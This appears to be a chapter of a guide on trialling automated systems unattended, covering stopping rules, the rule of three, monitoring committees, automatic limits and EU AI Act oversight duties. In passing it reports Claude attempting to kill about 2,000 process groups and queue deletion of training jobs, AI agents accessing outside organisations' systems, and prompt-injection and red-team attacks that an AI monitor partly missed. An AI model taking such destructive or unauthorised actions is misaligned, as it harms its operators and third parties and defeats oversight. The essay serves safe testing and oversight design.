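Real trading breaks the assumptions behind these figures. Nobody knows μ and σ before the trial, and the answer is sensitive to both. If the standard deviation is $750, the chance that a $5,000 limit eventually halts the good program rises from 13.5% to 41%. Losing days also tend to cluster, and a program that suited last year's market may not suit this year's. The balance doesn't move continuously, either. If the firm checks only at the close of each day, the 37% figure falls to about 33%, but the loss when the program halts exceeds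 the limit by roughly $290 on average. A single very bad day could take the balance far past the limit before anyone can act.

Some firms measure the loss from the highest balance so far instead of from the starting balance. With a $5,000 limit, this stops a bad program sooner, after about 57 days on average. But without an end date, it eventually stops every program, including the good one, which lasts about 219 days on average. The rule therefore needs a fixed end date or a wider limit.

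Checking many shops creates a similar problem. Suppose the chain will halt the whole trial if any shop throws away more than £400 of ready meals in a week, and a shop with sound software has a 1% chance of doing so in any given week. Thirty shops over twelve weeks give 360 chances of a false alarm. If these are independent, the chain has a 97% chance of halting a trial of sound software. To reduce that to 5%, the chain would have to raise the threshold until a shop with sound software exceeded it in only about one week in 7,000. It would be more sensible to halt the trial only in the shop that breached the limit, and to set a separate limit on total waste across all 30.

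### What a clean run proves about rare failures

Loss limits deal with results that build up gradually, but they are little help with a failure that happens once in thousands of decisions and does great damage. People also tend to overestimate how much a run without such a failure proves.

Suppose the system makes n independent decisions, each with the same probability p of a serious failure. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly:

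95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 1,000 clean decisions, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were that high or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. A chain that places 3,000 orders a day could still average nine serious failures a day. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, it needs 30,000 clean decisions.

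The bound holds only if someone would have noticed any failure. If the only check is a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, then 1,000 decisions with no noticed failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.2%.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent, which is often the assumption less likely to hold. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that a coding agent would read. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If repeating a scenario adds almost no new information, the sample is effectively 72 and the bound is about 4%. The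 attacks had also been tuned against an older model, so the result doesn't cover attacks tuned against the current ones.

Orders in a shop depend on each other in the same way. If the software mishandles clock changes, it may get every order wrong on the night of a change and no others. A twelve-week trial could cover a quarter of a million orders without including one of those nights.

Some failures are so costly that a clean record will never be long enough to rule them out. A $1 million failure matters even if it happens only once in 100,000 decisions, because it then costs an average of $10 per decision. Ruling out that failure rate takes about 300,000 decisions without a failure. It is usually easier to make such a failure impossible, for instance by having the supplier reject any order above 200 lasagnes.

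### Who should hold the power to stop

Someone has to read the results and apply the stopping rule, but people who know how a trial is going may start to behave differently. Clinical trials have a well-tested solution, the independent data monitoring committee, which usually consists of a few doctors and at least one statistician who have no other role in the trial and no financial interest in the treatment.

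A separate statistician sends the committee interim results for each treatment group. The doctors treating the patients don't see this comparison, and normally the company paying for the trial doesn't either. They may see combined figures, such as how many patients have joined. If the doctors knew that the new drug was slightly ahead after six months, some might stop enrolling patients who could be assigned to the other group. The committee meets on a schedule fixed in advance and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The company or institution running the trial usually makes the final decision.

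The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why this helps. Doctors were giving heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they believed this would prevent sudden deaths. In 1989, the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs. In *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, Echt and colleagues (1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A doctor with a handful of patients would have seen their heartbeats improve and could not have detected the higher death rate.

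Each time a committee checks the accumulating data, it has another chance to mistake random variation for a real effect. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated that five looks, each at the usual 5% significance level, raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Stopping boundaries correct for this by requiring stronger evidence than usual at each look. Under a widely used method from O'Brien and Fleming (1979), a trial with five evenly spaced looks stops at the first look only if the result is at least 4.56 standard errors from zero. The threshold falls to 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 at the later looks.

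For the trading program, checked every 12 days over 60 days, this boundary is a fixed limit of about $7,900 on total losses. The program would have to lose an average of $658 a day to be halted at the first look, but only $132 a day at the last. A program that breaks even on average has about a 2.5% chance of being halted for losses, and one that loses an average of $50 a day has only about a 10% chance. The boundary therefore suits a firm that wants strong proof before it abandons a system. Monitoring committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, and a firm worried about its money should do the same.

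At a supermarket chain, one person in finance with no stake in the software could read the daily figures and apply the stopping rule. Shop managers and the director who proposed the trial would hear only that the trial was continuing. The person in finance should be able to halt the system but not edit it or change an order.

Monitoring committees treat their boundaries as guides because no list of rules covers everything. The chain should therefore allow an unplanned halt if two named people agree in writing that somebody's safety is at risk. It should not allow one because the results are disappointing, since that would make the written limits meaningless.

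### Automatic limits and human watchers

Software can apply many stopping rules by itself. It checks every decision and acts before a person could intervene. In Anthropic's study, an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

The most useful automatic limits act before the harm. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A limit on losses would have triggered only after the jobs were gone. The chain can use both kinds, with a maximum order size to block absurd orders and a waste limit to catch a gradual drift towards over-ordering.

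An automatic limit catches only the problems its designers built it to detect. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with artificial examples, the check at first missed 12% of them. Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting, and the miss rate fell to 7%. Because these attacks were built to find weak points, the miss rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, but they show that a strong check can have gaps nobody knows about until someone looks for them. A simple cap on order size would stop an order for 900 lasagnes but miss one that is too small, such as 45 in a week when customers want 90.

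After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking its user to approve each action. The most troublesome sessions therefore depend on user approval, which performed worse than auto mode in Anthropic's own study. Users may read more carefully after a string of blocks, but the study didn't test that. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to answer, so the agent waits, which is safer. Designers should choose that outcome deliberately and have the system stop in a safe state.

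Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its own figures show that testers missed commands that appeared among dozens of routine prompts. That evidence applies less to someone who reviews two major changes a week and knows that each one matters. Automatic limits are better for frequent decisions with recognisable faults, while human review is better for rare decisions and for faults that nobody thought to define.

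Limits also affect what the trial measures. If the chain will keep its cap of 200 lasagnes after the trial, the cap is part of the system, and a blocked order is one of the system's results. If the cap exists only for the trial, the chain is testing a safer system than the one it will later run.

### When not to run a system unattended

Stopping rules depend on someone being able to halt the system while the damage is still acceptable. If no one can, a hands-off trial is the wrong test.

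The clearest case for limiting unattended running is when a failure could cause irreversible harm. A business can write off wasted food, but nobody can undo a fatal dose or recover a deleted database that had no backup. When even one failure is intolerable, a low failure rate may still be too high, and a trial of practical length can't prove that the rate is low enough.

A system may also harm people who never agreed to take part. A firm that trades its own money bears its own losses, but a driverless car puts pedestrians at risk, and software that decides bail affects people who are in no position to refuse. Harm to outsiders is also harder to notice, because they may not know that a test is under way or whom to tell. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had accessed the systems of outside organisations. A firm therefore can't assume that a trial puts only its own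 staff and property at risk just because it intended to test nothing else.

Some failures become visible too late. A rough estimate of the exposure is:

loss before the system stops = loss per day × (days to notice + days for the halt to take effect)

Suppose a fault wastes £50 of food a day in each of 30 shops, or £1,500 a day in all. If the chain checks its waste figures weekly, and orders already on their way take another three days to work through, it could lose £15,000. Checking daily would reduce that to £6,000. However, a stopping rule based on results can't halt a failure that doesn't show up in them. For example, if software that screens job applicants wrongly rejects good ones, the employer may never find out.

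These conditions call for judgement, as insulin delivery illustrates. Too much insulin can kill, yet *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* (Kadiyala, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 24 teenagers each spent eight weeks on a system that set their doses without being told about meals. An ethics committee had approved it. The glucose sensor would show a dangerous fall quickly, and users could not switch off the alarm for urgently low glucose. Participants could still ask the algorithm to deliver insulin more or less intensively, so the trial was not strictly hands-off. The harm could have been irreversible, but the trial had consent, fast detection and a person able to respond. If any one of these had been missing, the case for running it would have been much weaker.

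### What European law requires

The European Union turned some of these concerns into legal duties in its AI Act of 2024, which it amended in July 2026. The relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or policing, and safety components in certain regulated products. The high-risk category also includes software that allocates tasks to shop staff according to their individual behaviour, but not software that orders a shop's stock.

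Article 14, as worded in SpringLex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent it. The powers to reverse a decision and stop the system are more useful, and a permanent hands-off arrangement that removed both would be hard to reconcile with the article.

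The EU AI Act exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Article 60 covers these tests for high-risk systems. The provider must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. In some countries, no reply within 30 days can count as approval. The test may last up to six months, with one possible extension of six more. Qualified people must oversee it and be able to effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the provider must reduce the risk immediately or, failing that, suspend or end the test.

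According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, participants must also freely give informed consent before the test, after learning its purpose and any inconvenience to them. Law enforcement is exempt where asking for consent would make the test impossible, provided the test doesn't harm the people involved. Everyone else can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

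The 2026 amendment left the wording of Article 14 alone but postponed it.

| Provision | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, human oversight | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, human oversight | High-risk AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 60, real-world testing | Annex III uses and products in Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2026 |

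The rules for tests therefore already apply, while the general duty to design for oversight does not. The amendment also extended Article 60 to Section A products, which include medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests under its own framework. Those frameworks must include most of Article 60's conditions, but they need not include the power to reverse the system's decisions, which would be impossible for a turn a car has already made.

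A firm can still prevent ordinary staff from overriding a high-risk system during a test, but it can't remove the qualified overseer who can reverse a decision. The firm should log any reversal by the overseer and count it as an intervention. Other laws also apply, including those on data protection, so a firm that may fall under the Act should take legal advice before it designs the trial around a locked screen.

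### Working up to an unattended run

A designer who isn't ready for a hands-off trial can collect much of the same evidence more safely. The options below are ordered from least to most risky, and each can uncover faults that the previous one could not.

The chain first runs a simulation, feeding last year's sales to the software and calculating what the software's orders would have earned. A simulation can cover a year in an afternoon, including Christmas and both clock changes, and the chain can add invented events such as a supplier's bankruptcy. But sales records understate demand when a product was out of stock, and the simulation includes only problems that somebody thought to add.

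The software can then run alongside the staff, recording each morning the orders it would place while managers place their own without seeing them. This tests the software on live data, including broken feeds, at no risk to the shops. It also provides a large sample. With 100 orders a day in each of 30 shops, four weeks produce 84,000 proposals, and a simple program can search them for absurd quantities. If there are none, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about one in 28,000, as long as the proposals are independent. This stage can't show how the software would perform after its own mistakes, because each day it starts from stock that the managers ordered.

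We can learn that only by letting the software act, and it should start where mistakes are small and reversible. Tinned soup is a better choice than lasagne, since a shop can sell surplus soup next month. Three shops with a cap on each order would be enough to test the lock, the log and the stopping rule, though far too few to measure an average effect. Project Deal also kept its stakes low, but Anthropic still does not regard the project's no-consultation design as a model for real use.

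The chain should also extend the system to more shops in steps. If it chooses the next shops at random, those still waiting provide a fair comparison. At every step, it should recalculate the stopping thresholds, because more shops mean more false alarms, and write down in advance what result would justify the next step. After a major software update, it should go back to running the system alongside staff, because only the old version has a clean record.
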